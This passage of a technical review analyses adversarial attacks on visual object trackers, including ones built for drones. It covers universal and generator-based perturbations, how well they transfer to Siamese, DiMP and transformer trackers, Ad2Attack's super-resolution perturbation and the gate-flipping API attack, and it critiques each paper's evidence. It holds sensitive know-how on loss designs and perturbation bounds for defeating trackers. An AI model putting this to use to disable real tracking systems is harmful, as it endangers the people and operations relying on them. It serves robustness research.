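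They tested rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, and took the damage at every rate as a sign that the attack works on unseen videos, but at a rate of 1 there are no unseen videos. They don't state the rate for the main results, so many or all of the videos behind EUSA's best scores may have helped to shape the pattern. Choosing videos by their gradients adds to the problem, because the attacker needs the benchmark's videos to make the choice.

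The lowest rate provides better evidence. With ten training videos, precision fell by 35 points over the whole benchmark. Those ten videos could account for at most 10 of the points, even if precision on them had dropped from 100 per cent to zero. The other 90 must therefore have lost at least 25/0.9 ≈ 28 points on average. So a pattern made from ten frames, with pixel changes no larger than 9, lowered precision on unseen videos.

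EUSA's claim of universality is plausible, but its headline numbers do not measure it. The VOT2018 results might have been a cleaner test if the pattern had been computed on OTB2015, but the paper does not specify this either. Even then, the test videos would not have been fully separate, since Bertinetto and colleagues noted that many videos in the early VOT benchmarks came from other collections, including OTB. Computing the pattern on the GOT-10k training videos would have avoided the problem. Li and colleagues had already done much the same, so their evidence for universality across videos is stronger.

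Later attacks also optimised perturbations directly. In *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024) extended their frame-by-frame attack with a universal pattern learned offline from training datasets. Applying the pattern takes one addition per frame, and the tracker runs at close to its original speed.

*Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) applies the approach to systems that outline an object's shape in every frame instead of drawing a box around it. The attack adds the same bounded pattern to every frame and maximises the difference between the outlines produced with and without it. The pattern covers the entire frame and the object can be anywhere in it, so the attack cannot assume the object is near the middle, as attacks on a tracker's search region can.

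## Transfer to trackers the attacker has not seen, from Siamese networks to transformers

Most of the scores so far come from white-box attacks. An attacker who does not know which tracker is running has to train on a substitute and hope that the attack transfers. The trackers below have different clean scores, so the easiest way to compare them is by the share of its clean score that each one loses. For example, a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 is a loss of 50 per cent.

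### CSA on other trackers

Yan and colleagues took the search-region generator they had trained on SiamRPN++ and ran it unchanged against three other trackers on LaSOT.

| Tracker | Success, no attack | Success under CSA | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiamRPN++ (white-box) | 0.496 | 0.180 | 64% |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.458 | 0.400 | 13% |
| DaSiamRPN with UpdateNet | 0.465 | 0.399 | 14% |
| DiMP | 0.559 | 0.492 | 12% |

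The CSA paper calls this transferability impressive, but the attack kept only about a fifth of its effect. DaSiamRPN has anchors and output maps like those of SiamRPN++, and UpdateNet adds a small network that refreshes DaSiamRPN's template. DiMP has no anchors and trains a classifier during the video. All three trackers lost nearly the same share of their performance, so a similar output stage did not help the attack here. However, DaSiamRPN differs from SiamRPN++ in its backbone, a variant of the small AlexNet, and in its older form of correlation.

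Nakka and Salzmann later reran CSA on a wider set of trackers and compared it with their own stored pattern. Both attacks came from generators trained on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, and both had a perturbation bound of 8. Three of the new trackers, SiamBAN, SiamCAR and Ocean-online, are anchor-free Siamese trackers. Ocean-online also has a classifier that keeps training on the video. The table gives success scores on OTB100.

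| Tracker | No attack | CSA on the template | CSA on search regions | Stored pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.281 | 0.212 |
| SiamBAN | 0.692 | 0.590 | 0.371 | 0.198 |
| SiamCAR | 0.696 | 0.657 | 0.373 | 0.292 |
| Ocean-online | 0.669 | 0.614 | 0.390 | 0.338 |
| DiMP | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.641 | 0.638 |

CSA's search-region attack transferred to the purely Siamese trackers with almost no loss of effectiveness. SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 had lost 50 per cent of its score in the white-box version of this rerun; in the transfer test, SiamBAN and SiamCAR each lost 46 per cent and the MobileNet tracker lost 57 per cent. Nakka and Salzmann criticise earlier generators for transferring poorly, a criticism that fits the DaSiamRPN result but not the results in their own table.

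CSA seems to have mostly shrunk Ocean-online's predicted box, while the stored pattern also moved it off the target. Under CSA, the tracker's success score fell to 0.390, but its predicted centre was within 20 pixels of the true one in 64.5 per cent of frames. The stored pattern lowered success only a little further, to 0.338, but it reduced precision, the share of frames within that 20-pixel limit, to 44.0 per cent.

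### The false box matters more than the shared pattern

Nakka and Salzmann argue that their perturbation transfers better than CSA's because every search region receives the same one, which forces the generator to learn something general. Their own experiments do not support this. They also trained a generator without the false box, using only CSA's cooling and shrinking losses, and stored one of its patterns. The main difference between that pattern and CSA is the sharing. On OTB100 it was weaker than CSA against every tracker that CSA had seriously harmed:

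| Tracker | CSA on search regions | Stored pattern, CSA's losses only | Stored pattern with the false box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | 0.281 | 0.408 | 0.212 |
| SiamBAN | 0.371 | 0.478 | 0.198 |
| SiamCAR | 0.373 | 0.567 | 0.292 |
| Ocean-online | 0.390 | 0.592 | 0.338 |

The same order holds for these four trackers on LaSOT. Sharing one pattern therefore weakened the attack on unseen trackers, but adding the false box strengthened it by more than that loss. This may be because the generator draws an object-like patch where the false box should be. Networks that represent the real target differently may still all identify the patch as an object.

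The terms that control the false box's shape and shrink the real one also matter more on some unseen trackers. Adding them to the two terms that act on scores lowered precision from 0.328 to 0.272 on the MobileNet tracker, from 0.531 to 0.374 on SiamCAR, and from 0.592 to 0.440 on Ocean-online. The SiamCAR result is surprising because that tracker has no anchors and predicts boxes in a different format from the one the generator learned to manipulate.

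The attack is more sensitive to its settings when it transfers to other trackers. Against SiamRPN++ itself, the false box worked about equally well at any distance from two to eight cells. SiamBAN's precision was 0.252 with the false box at four cells, but 0.409 at six and 0.489 at eight. Increasing the weight on the false box's score tenfold also weakened the transfer, raising SiamCAR's success from 0.292 to 0.562, or 81 per cent of its clean score.

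Nakka and Salzmann copied their weights from CSA, so they may not have tuned them on the victim trackers. But another attacker could easily pick worse weights and could not tell without access to those trackers.

### Backbones and matching designs

Chen and colleagues measured transfer between backbones more systematically. They trained their generator, UEN, with a bound of 16 on each of three closely related trackers and tested each version on all three. The table gives the percentage of its success score that each victim tracker lost on OTB100.

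| UEN trained on | SiamRPN (AlexNet) | SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiamRPN (AlexNet) | 94.6 | 24.5 | 38.9 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | 59.9 | 99.5 | 62.0 |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 38.5 | 27.0 | 85.6 |

Every generator did far more damage to the tracker it was trained on than to the other two. Transfer also depended on direction: a generator trained on MobileNet cut the ResNet-50 tracker's performance by 62 per cent, but one trained on ResNet-50 cut the MobileNet tracker's by only 27 per cent. Similarity between the two backbones cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The choice of substitute therefore matters too, and here the smaller network was the better one to train on.

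Nakka and Salzmann's stored pattern also transferred from ResNet-50 to MobileNet, where it caused a 68 per cent drop with half of UEN's bound. UEN's objective may explain the difference, since raising scores in the corners of the map works only if the perturbation pushes them almost to their limits. A perturbation probably has a weaker effect on an unfamiliar network and fails to push the scores that far. Nakka and Salzmann's results support this explanation, since their attack on unseen trackers weakened when they moved the false box ten cells out.

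Li and colleagues trained their template pattern and patch on SiamFC++ with a GoogLeNet backbone. On the GOT-10k validation videos, the attack cost that tracker 80 per cent of its average overlap. The same patterns lowered the AlexNet version's overlap by 31 per cent, from 0.720 to 0.496. They then tried three trackers of other designs on OTB2015:

| Tracker | No attack | Under attack | Share lost |
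| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiamFC++ (white-box) | 0.642 | 0.063 | 90% |
| Ocean | 0.672 | 0.237 | 65% |
| SiamRPN++ | 0.676 | 0.418 | 38% |
| SiamRPN | 0.666 | 0.483 | 27% |

The attack degraded Ocean most. Ocean is anchor-free like SiamFC++, and the attack's false labels describe a box in the anchor-free way. The similar output stage may have helped the attack transfer, although a similar output stage had not helped CSA against DaSiamRPN.

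These patterns are visible and their strength has no hard limit, so some of the harm could come from any disturbance that strong. Li and colleagues tested this on SiamFC++, where random patterns of similar appearance lowered average overlap only to 0.736. They report no such test for the other trackers.

The results suggest that attacks transfer between trackers that extract and compare features in similar ways. SiamBAN and SiamCAR share SiamRPN++'s ResNet-50 backbone and channel-by-channel correlation, and the performance of both dropped sharply. The MobileNet tracker shares only the correlation, and its performance dropped about as much. SiamFC shares neither, and in Nakka and Salzmann's earlier test it lost under 2 per cent. DaSiamRPN, which also shares neither, lost 13 per cent. The correlation may therefore matter more than the backbone, but UEN's weak transfer from ResNet-50 to MobileNet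 shows that a shared correlation is not enough.

### Steering transfers less well than disruption

An attacker can make a tracker lose its target by moving the predicted box to any wrong location. Steering the tracker requires moving the box in a particular direction, but a perturbation that moves one network's box to the left may move another's down or not far enough.

On OTB100, Nakka and Salzmann's stored pattern disrupted SiamBAN and the MobileNet tracker about equally, with success scores of 0.198 and 0.212. But when they used their twelve directional patterns to hold the box at a fixed offset from the target, the MobileNet tracker stayed near the intended path in 54.4 per cent of frames and SiamBAN in 25.7 per cent. The next table gives averages over four benchmarks, with a perturbation bound of 16.

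| Tracker | Near the path, constant direction | Near the path, constant offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | 0.627 | 0.487 |
| SiamBAN | 0.507 | 0.350 |
| SiamCAR | 0.536 | 0.331 |
| Ocean-online | 0.335 | 0.301 |

Li and colleagues' patch shows a smaller gap. On SiamFC++ with AlexNet, overlap with the chosen path was 0.327, compared with 0.840 on the tracker they trained against. Their random patterns, a baseline for an ineffective attack, scored about 0.14 on this path. Measured from that baseline, the attack on the new backbone kept 27 per cent of its steering effect and 37 per cent of its disruptive effect. They give no steering scores for Ocean, SiamRPN++ or SiamRPN.

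### Why DiMP resists

DiMP was unusually resistant to the stored pattern in Nakka and Salzmann's tests. Its success score on OTB100 fell only from 0.650 to 0.638, which they attribute to online updating.

The cause is more likely to be how much of the tracker depends on the updated part. Updating alone cannot explain the result, because Ocean-online also updates and lost half its score on the same videos. Guo and colleagues had also found that updating did not protect SiamRPN++ from SPARK. DiMP relies on its updated classifier to locate the target. Ocean-online mixes the scores of its updated classifier with those of an ordinary Siamese branch and takes its box from a regression branch that never changes. The attack can still work on those fixed parts.

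DiMP might also learn to ignore the stored pattern, since the same false object appears at the same place in every crop and the classifier trains on background as well as on the target. This can't fully explain DiMP's resistance either, because DiMP withstood CSA equally well on OTB100, and CSA computes a new perturbation for each frame.

DiMP resists perturbations made for Siamese networks, but an attacker with its weights can defeat it. When Chen and colleagues trained UEN against DiMP itself, DiMP's confidence on OTB100 fell from 89.2 to 0.1, and its "capture" score, apparently the share of frames in which it reports a target, fell from 97.5 to 0. The tracker stopped moving its box.

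Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024), in *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers*, exclude DiMP from their CSA tests, reasoning that it has no template or search region. But Yan and colleagues perturbed DiMP's search region in every frame. This is possible because DiMP crops each frame around the target's last position.

### Long videos and corrupted updates

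On LaSOT, whose test videos average about 2,500 frames, DiMP did much worse. The stored pattern lowered its success score from 0.569 to 0.412. Nakka and Salzmann suggest that once the tracker drifts to a wrong position, it trains its classifier on the wrong part of the image, and the damage builds up over a long video. But trackers that never update also lost more on LaSOT, as the share of the success score lost to the stored pattern shows:

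| Tracker | Updates online | OTB100 | UAV123 | LaSOT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | no | 68% | 55% | 75% |
| SiamBAN | no | 71% | 59% | 81% |
| SiamCAR | no | 58% | 59% | 83% |
| Ocean-online | yes | 49% | 53% | 74% |
| DiMP | yes | 2% | 9% | 28% |

From OTB100 to LaSOT, the performance loss grew by about 25 percentage points for DiMP and Ocean-online, and also for SiamCAR, which has no updates to corrupt. Losing the target early hurts performance more on a long video, whether or not the tracker updates. Running DiMP on LaSOT with its updates switched off would separate the effect of corrupted updates from that of video length, but Nakka and Salzmann report no such test.

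Their steering results support the idea somewhat better. On the fixed-offset path, Ocean-online stayed near the chosen position in 11.3 per cent of frames on OTB100 and 52.1 per cent on LaSOT. No other tracker's share rose nearly as much, and SiamCAR's fell from 29.5 to 23.2 per cent. A classifier that trains for a long time on the attacker's chosen position would behave like this.

The VOT2018 results are also consistent with this. Each restart gives the classifier a correct example before errors can accumulate. The stored pattern raised the number of restarts from 69 to 1,075 for SiamBAN and from 60 to 680 for SiamCAR, but only from 47 to 316 for Ocean-online and from 64 to 95 for DiMP. DiMP's EAO fell from 0.323 to 0.235. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because CSA's search-region attack appeared to raise DiMP's EAO to 0.367.

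The false box helped less consistently against DiMP than against Siamese trackers. On VOT2018, the stored pattern trained without it caused only 57 restarts and left DiMP's EAO at 0.350, so the false box accounts for most of the damage there. On LaSOT, however, the pattern trained without it lowered DiMP's success score to 0.390, slightly below the full version's 0.412.

### Transformer trackers

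Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné ran CSA's published generators, which had been trained on SiamRPN++, against three transformer trackers. They perturbed both the template and the search region, and they mention no limit on the size of CSA's perturbation. TransT extracts features from the template and search region with a convolutional network, then combines them using attention. MixFormer combines the template and search region while extracting features. ROMTrack does this too, and also carries over information about the target's appearance from the previous frame. The table gives average overlap on the 180 test videos of GOT-10k.

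| Tracker | Type | No attack | CSA | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROMTrack | transformer | 0.729 | 0.716 | 2% |
| TransT | transformer | 0.723 | 0.679 | 6% |
| MixFormer | transformer | 0.696 | 0.638 | 8% |
| SiamRPN | Siamese | 0.406 | 0.382 | 6% |
| DaSiamRPN | Siamese | 0.389 | 0.314 | 19% |

CSA barely affected the transformers, but it had no greater effect on SiamRPN. The study includes no Siamese tracker with ResNet-50, the kind that CSA had harmed most in Nakka and Salzmann's rerun, so it cannot show how much of the transformers' resistance comes from attention. The benchmark may also make the trackers look more robust than they are, because a small error has less time to grow in short videos. The 180 validation videos of GOT-10k average under 120 frames, compared with about 590 on OTB100, and the test videos are similarly short.

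TransT is the most informative case because it uses ResNet-50, like SiamRPN++, but replaces correlation with attention. It lost 6 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for SiamBAN and SiamCAR. The benchmarks differ, but such a large gap is consistent with the suggestion that the matching step matters more than the backbone.

CSA's effects were again small on the VOT2022 benchmark, which scores both boxes and object outlines. CSA lowered the EAO of a version of TransT from 0.299 to 0.285 for boxes and from 0.500 to 0.458 for outlines. For a version of MixFormer, the box score rose from 0.303 to 0.308, while the outline score fell from 0.589 to 0.562. A separate network draws the outlines in that tracker, so the drop in outline score is weak evidence of how CSA affects the transformer.

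Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues conclude that transformers with stronger attention between template and search region are more robust. Their results for the CSA attack on GOT-10k only partly support this. ROMTrack, which models this relation most heavily, lost the least performance, but MixFormer lost slightly more than the simpler TransT.

As with DiMP, resistance to a transferred attack does not mean the tracker is robust. RTAA, the frame-by-frame attack of Jia and colleagues, lowered TransT's average overlap from 0.723 to 0.048 when it used TransT's own gradients. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues could not run the same test on MixFormer or ROMTrack because RTAA needs both a classification and a regression output for every candidate box, and these trackers do not provide both. An attacker with the weights could write a loss for the outputs these trackers do provide, but the study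 did not try this.

The study also tested the IoU attack, which does not need the victim tracker's weights but queries the tracker repeatedly on every frame. It did more damage than CSA to all three transformers and lowered ROMTrack's average overlap to 0.597. On SiamBAN it did less damage than CSA. Nakka and Salzmann measured a success score of 0.513 under the IoU attack, against 0.371 under CSA and 0.198 under their stored pattern. A perturbation trained on a Siamese network can therefore beat repeated queries on a Siamese victim, but CSA's did not do so on the transformers. The study did not try an attack with a false box, which had transferred best among Siamese trackers.

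*Only Once Attack* (2023) makes a more optimistic claim. It trains a U-Net generator to perturb only the template in the first frame, using one loss that lowers the tracker's scores and another that reduces the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. According to its abstract, the attack works on Siamese, online-updating and transformer trackers without retraining, with a maximum drop of 68.7 per cent.

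It is unclear from the abstract which tracker's performance dropped by that amount, or whether the generator had been trained on that tracker. If attacking the template alone transferred well to unseen trackers, it would be a considerable advance on CSA, whose template attack reduced performance by only 6 per cent for SiamCAR and almost nothing for DiMP on OTB100.

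## 2022 to 2026: attacks designed for drone trackers

Drones use visual trackers to film people, follow vehicles and monitor traffic. Researchers developed the early attacks mainly on ordinary video, such as the sports clips and street scenes of OTB100. Since 2022, several groups have designed attacks for aerial footage, including one that exploits a method for saving computation in trackers built for drones.

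### What changes in aerial footage

*Ad2Attack* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes targets seen from a drone as small, variable in size and easy to confuse with the background. For a car 15 pixels wide, SiamRPN++ cuts out a search region of 60 by 60 pixels and enlarges it to 255 by 255. The grid of candidate positions then reaches 23 pixels in the original frame from the last predicted centre, compared with 76 pixels for a 50-pixel target. If the drone turns and the image shifts by 30 pixels between frames, the small car falls outside the grid even without an attack.

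Enlarging the crop also gives the attacker more values to change. The camera recorded about 10,800 pixel values in that 60-pixel square, and an attacker who can change only the frame is limited to those. An attack on the enlarged crop can change 195,000 values separately, so its perturbation can contain detail too fine for the camera frame to hold.

Drones also have little computing power to spare. Older correlation-filter trackers run in real time on a single CPU but are less accurate than Siamese trackers, so researchers have developed lighter Siamese and transformer trackers.

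The usual aerial benchmarks are UAV123 (123 videos), UAVTrack112 (112), DTB70 (70), UAVDT (50) and VisDrone2018 (35). UAV123 also has a version at 10 frames a second, in which targets move about three times as far between frames as in the original.

Nakka and Salzmann's stored pattern, trained on general footage, also worked on the drone videos in UAV123. The table gives success scores for a perturbation bound of 8.

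| Tracker | No attack | CSA on search regions | Stored pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | 0.602 | 0.288 | 0.273 |
| SiamBAN | 0.603 | 0.299 | 0.250 |
| SiamCAR | 0.619 | 0.270 | 0.255 |
| Ocean-online | 0.584 | 0.264 | 0.274 |
| DiMP | 0.633 | 0.593 | 0.579 |

The stored pattern clearly beat CSA on OTB100, but on UAV123 the two are close on every tracker except SiamBAN. UAV123's longer videos and greater camera motion may have narrowed the gap. The stored pattern still lowered precision more than CSA did, to 0.371 for the MobileNet tracker compared with 0.466 under CSA.

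### Ad2Attack perturbs the image while resizing it

Trackers resize every crop, and Ad2Attack (Adaptive Adversarial Attack) adds its perturbation during that step. It shrinks the search region, then enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which normally restores lost detail. Fu and colleagues trained this network to restore the image in a way that misleads the tracker.

The network enlarges the image in stages. Each stage doubles the width and height by ordinary interpolation and adds a learned correction, which contains both restored detail and the perturbation. Much of the computation takes place on small images, which saves time. The number of stages, n, depends on how much of the previous frame the search region covered:

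n = ⌊√(255 × Q)⌋

Q is the search region's share of the frame's area, and the brackets mean rounding down. The attack first shrinks the crop by a factor of 2ⁿ. For a frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, the formula gives:

| Target width | Search region in the frame | Stages | Crop width after shrinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 pixels | 40 pixels | 0 | 255 pixels |
| 20 pixels | 80 pixels | 1 | 128 pixels |
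| 50 pixels | 201 pixels | 3 | 32 pixels |
| 100 pixels | 402 pixels | 6 | 4 pixels |

The rule is meant to protect small targets, which would lose too much detail if the attack shrank them further. As printed, though, it can't work for very small or large targets. A target narrower than about 15 pixels gets no stages and therefore no perturbation, while a 100-pixel target would have to be rebuilt from a 4 by 4 image. An implementation would need a minimum and a maximum number of stages.

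### Ad2Attack's loss

The loss has three parts. One of them, the score-reversal loss, is the sum of the change in target probability at target positions in the clean classification map and the change in background probability at background positions. If the attack lowers the target probability at one position from 0.98 to 0.20 and the background probability at another from 0.99 to 0.30, the sum is −0.78 − 0.69 = −1.47. Training pushes this sum down, which makes the target look like background and the background look like a target.

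The formula that picks the background positions is doubtful because it selects those with a background probability below a negative threshold, and probabilities cannot be negative. Taken literally, it would select no positions, and the loss would only suppress the target.

The box-drift loss acts on the regression map:

L_drift = 10 × average of max(Rw + Rh, −5) − average of min(Rx² + Ry², 10)

Its first term shrinks the box, much like CSA's shrinking loss. The second pushes the box's centre away from where the tracker would otherwise put it, in any direction. SiamRPN++ multiplies Rx by the anchor's width, so an Rx of 0.5 moves the box of a 64-pixel anchor by 32 pixels. The limit of 10 allows a shift of about 200 pixels, well past the edge of the search region, so it hardly restrains the attack.

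The third part is an L2 penalty like CSA's, with a weight of 700. Fu and colleagues set no perturbation bound and report no SSIM, so it is hard to compare their attack's visibility with other attacks'.

### The training tracker suffers least

The network was trained on GOT-10k crops to attack SiamRPN++, then run against seven Siamese trackers. These are average success scores over UAV123, UAVDT and UAVTrack112:

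| Tracker | No attack | Ad2Attack | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiamCAR | 0.605 | 0.123 | 80% |
| SiamGAT | 0.611 | 0.185 | 70% |
| SiamAPN | 0.569 | 0.173 | 70% |
| SiamAPN++ | 0.572 | 0.219 | 62% |
| HiFT | 0.543 | 0.263 | 52% |
| SiamMask | 0.596 | 0.334 | 44% |
| SiamRPN++ | 0.583 | 0.354 | 39% |

SiamRPN++ lost the smallest share, although it was the only white-box victim in the table. In transfer tests, the white-box victim usually loses the most. Fu and colleagues attribute SiamCAR's large drop to its reliance on the classification and centredness maps, which their loss function directly disrupts. They do not discuss why SiamRPN++ lost the least.

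The blur from shrinking and enlarging the image accounts for little of the damage to SiamAPN. When plain interpolation replaced the trained network, the tracker's success score on UAVDT fell only from 0.516 to 0.503. The trained network lowered it to 0.406 without a module that emphasises spatial detail, and to 0.170 with that module.

Jia, Li and Yuan (2024), in *A Robust UAV Tracking Solution in the Adversarial Environment*, reran Ad2Attack on SiamRPN++ and got an average success score of 0.357 on the same three benchmarks, almost exactly the original figure. A plain U-Net they trained with the same losses lowered the average to 0.155, so Ad2Attack's modest result on SiamRPN++ comes at least partly from its resampling network rather than the losses. However, they do not report how visible the U-Net's perturbations were, and a stronger perturbation may account for some of the difference.

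They also attacked only half of each video's frames, in one continuous block:

| Benchmark | No attack | Ad2Attack, all frames | Ad2Attack, half | U-Net, all frames | U-Net, half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAVTrack112 | 0.630 | 0.361 | 0.491 | 0.149 | 0.332 |
| UAV123 | 0.597 | 0.373 | 0.464 | 0.183 | 0.341 |
| UAVDT | 0.609 | 0.338 | 0.464 | 0.132 | 0.262 |

If a tracker recovered as soon as the attack stopped, its score should be about halfway between the clean and fully attacked scores. For Ad2Attack on UAVTrack112, the halfway score is 0.496 and the measured score is 0.491. For the U-Net, the halfway score is 0.390 but the measured score is only 0.332, and the shortfall is larger on UAVDT. The tracker therefore seems to stay lost after the stronger attack ends. Splitting the U-Net attack into two shorter blocks, with the same total number of frames, did slightly more damage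 on all three benchmarks.

Fu and colleagues also tested Ad2Attack against the SiamAPN tracker on an embedded computer, the Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier. In three real-world sequences the tracker soon lost its target, and the attack reached 72 frames a second.

### Other attacks on drones

*Attention-Enhanced One-Shot Attack against Single Object Tracking* (Jiang and Yin, 2023) adapted the one-shot template attack to drone video. The method still optimises a new perturbation for each video, so it is neither universal nor generated in one pass. It adds a loss meant to make the tracker take in distracting background around the target, which matters when the target is small and background fills much of the template.

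The attack lowered SiamRPN's success score on UAV123 from 0.595 to 0.176, but it lowered the score of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 only from 0.605 to 0.390. Random noise lowered the ResNet-50 tracker's score to 0.583. The strongest of the attack's loss functions lowered it to 0.416 on its own, so the others added little.

Their breakdown by type of difficulty gives some evidence that small targets are easier to attack:

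| Type of video | No attack | Under attack | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low resolution | 0.423 | 0.120 | 72% |
| background clutter | 0.419 | 0.167 | 60% |
| fast motion | 0.490 | 0.209 | 57% |
| camera motion | 0.588 | 0.259 | 56% |
| similar objects nearby | 0.508 | 0.275 | 46% |
| full occlusion | 0.329 | 0.183 | 44% |

Low-resolution videos had the largest loss of the twelve types. One video can belong to several types, so the table does not isolate the effect of target size. The loss was modest when similar objects were nearby, which is surprising because a weakened tracker should be more likely to follow a lookalike.

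Other researchers have attacked the drone rather than a recorded benchmark. *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a generator that perturbed a small drone's camera images in real time while the drone tracked a bottle. *FlyTrap* (2025) puts an adversarial pattern on an umbrella, and *Banshee* (2026) disturbs the camera's stabilising mount with sound. Like a universal perturbation, the umbrella's pattern has to work in many frames, but it must also work despite changes in distance and viewing angle.

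### How an adaptive tracker skips layers

*When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attacks the adaptive trackers now emerging for drones. Its method, Adversarial Path-Inversion (API), uses a perturbation generator to make these trackers run the wrong layers.

A vision transformer cuts its input images into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through a series of blocks. In an adaptive tracker, a small scoring network in front of a block produces a score, which the tracker compares with a threshold τ:

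gate = 1 if score > τ, otherwise 0

output = gate × B(x) + (1 − gate) × x

Here x denotes the tokens that reach the block, and B(x) is the block's output. The block runs only if the gate is 1; otherwise the tokens pass through unchanged, which saves computation. AVTrack gates ten blocks this way. SGLATrack instead selects one representative layer from its deeper layers, and LGTrack applies dynamic routing to only three blocks.

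The theoretical argument for attacking the gates is that no finite Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, exists at the threshold. When two inputs are on opposite sides of the threshold, the block runs for only one of them, so their outputs differ by some amount D however close the inputs are. If D is 1, the ratio is 50 for inputs 0.02 apart and 5,000 for inputs 0.0002 apart, and it grows without limit as the inputs approach each other.

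### Training API to flip the gates

API compares each gate's score with and without the perturbation. The scores here are logits, which the tracker converts to probabilities, and a positive logit means that the block runs. The path loss is

L_path = average of η × s

where s is the gate's logit under attack. The sign η is +1 if the block runs on the clean input and −1 if the tracker skips it.

Suppose a gate has a clean logit of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82, so its block runs and η is +1. A half-trained generator lowers the logit to 0.4. The probability is now 0.60 and the block still runs, but the gate's contribution to the loss has fallen from 1.5 to 0.4. At a logit of −0.3, the probability is 0.43, the tracker skips the block and the contribution is −0.3. For a block that the tracker normally skips, η is −1 and the same loss pushes the logit up.

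Unlike CSA's cooling loss, this loss has no margin, so it keeps decreasing as a gate's logit falls, even after the gate has flipped. For example, if two gates start with logits of 1.5 and both logits fall to −0.3, both gates flip and the average loss is −0.3. If one logit falls to −4 and the other stays at 1.5, only one gate flips, but the average loss is lower, at −1.25. A margin would focus the optimization more on gates that have not yet flipped.

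Training adds three supporting losses to the path loss. One makes the tracker's features under attack differ from its clean features, another flattens the map of target scores, and the third keeps the attacked crop close to the original. The generator trains on nine-frame segments of LaSOT's training videos while the tracker stays frozen.

API's generator computes a perturbation for each frame from two inputs, the current search region and a noise pattern learned during training. It encodes both as tokens, adds them and uses attention to find the most important positions. It keeps the full signal at those positions and only the noise part, at half strength, everywhere else. A decoder turns the result into a perturbation for the search region, and the template stays clean. The attack was much weaker without the learned noise, with AVTrack's success on DTB70 at 27.9 per cent, compared with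 8.2 per cent under the full attack.

The generator's last step keeps every change within the bound:

δ = 0.025 × tanh(raw output)

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no separate clipping is necessary. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 0.025 equals 6.4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A raw output of 1 changes a pixel value by 0.025 × 0.76 = 0.019, or 4.9 on the 0 to 255 scale.

### What API did to three trackers

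The table gives success scores in per cent for white-box attacks.

| Tracker | DTB70: clean | API | UAV123: clean | API | UAVDT: clean | API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVTrack | 65.0 | 8.2 | 66.8 | 7.5 | 58.7 | 8.5 |
| SGLATrack | 65.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 | 14.3 | 59.9 | 11.0 |
| LGTrack | 65.1 | 37.6 | 65.7 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 23.3 |

API nearly disabled AVTrack and SGLATrack and did more damage to AVTrack than retrained versions of earlier attacks. On DTB70, AVTrack's overlap with the target first fell below 0.5 after an average of 25 frames (less than a second at 30 frames per second), compared with 176 frames without an attack.

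LGTrack kept more than half its score under attack on DTB70 and UAV123. Liang, Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to its having few adjustable blocks, which fits their explanation of the attack. They also call LGTrack a stronger baseline, but its clean scores nearly match those of the other two trackers.

API transfers poorly between these three trackers, so the attacker needs to know which one is running. Liang, Wu and colleagues explain that each tracker has its own gates and thresholds, and a perturbation fitted to one set does not match another.

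Earlier attacks on adaptive networks had a different aim from API's. SlowFormer, for example, is designed to waste computation by making an image classifier run more layers. When adapted to AVTrack, it lowered success on UAV123 only from 66.8 to 65.3 per cent, so interfering with adaptive computation is not enough to reproduce API's effect.

### Does the threshold explain the damage?

The Lipschitz argument supports a weaker conclusion than Liang, Wu and colleagues draw from it. An arbitrarily small change can flip the gate if the input is exactly at a threshold, but the proof gives no reason to expect many inputs there. If a clean logit is 1.5 and the threshold is 0, the perturbation has to lower the logit by 1.5 to flip the gate. How easily it can do this depends on the network before the gate, not on the jump at the gate.

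Jumps can also occur in non-adaptive trackers such as SiamRPN++. If two distant candidate boxes have almost equal scores, a tiny change can switch the tracker's choice and move its output a long way. A very steep but continuous gate would have a finite Lipschitz constant and be almost as easy to flip as a hard one, so an infinite constant is a poor measure of how vulnerable a tracker is in practice.

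The measured flip rates are better evidence. They give the share of AVTrack's gates that changed state under attack.

| Benchmark | Blocks 2–4 | Blocks 5–7 | Blocks 8–11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DTB70 | 4.3% | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| UAV123 | 4.7% | 65.0% | 92.7% |
| UAVDT | 4.5% | 64.2% | 91.5% |
| VisDrone2018 | 5.7% | 61.4% | 86.0% |

These rates provide some of the evidence the argument lacked. A perturbation within API's bound can flip most of the deeper gates on ordinary inputs, so the attack doesn't depend on rare inputs that lie near a threshold.

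These results do not show that clean inputs lie near the thresholds. In the early blocks, where the perturbation has had little chance to grow, about 95 per cent of gates kept their state. By the deep blocks, the tokens have passed through many layers and several changed routes, so they may be far from their clean values. This kind of growth also makes ordinary deep networks vulnerable. Random noise left AVTrack's success on DTB70 at 61.8 per cent, which also suggests that most inputs aren't so close to the thresholds that any small disturbance makes the tracker fail. The paper doesn't report the distances of clean logits from their thresholds or the flip rates for smaller perturbations, either of which would settle the question.

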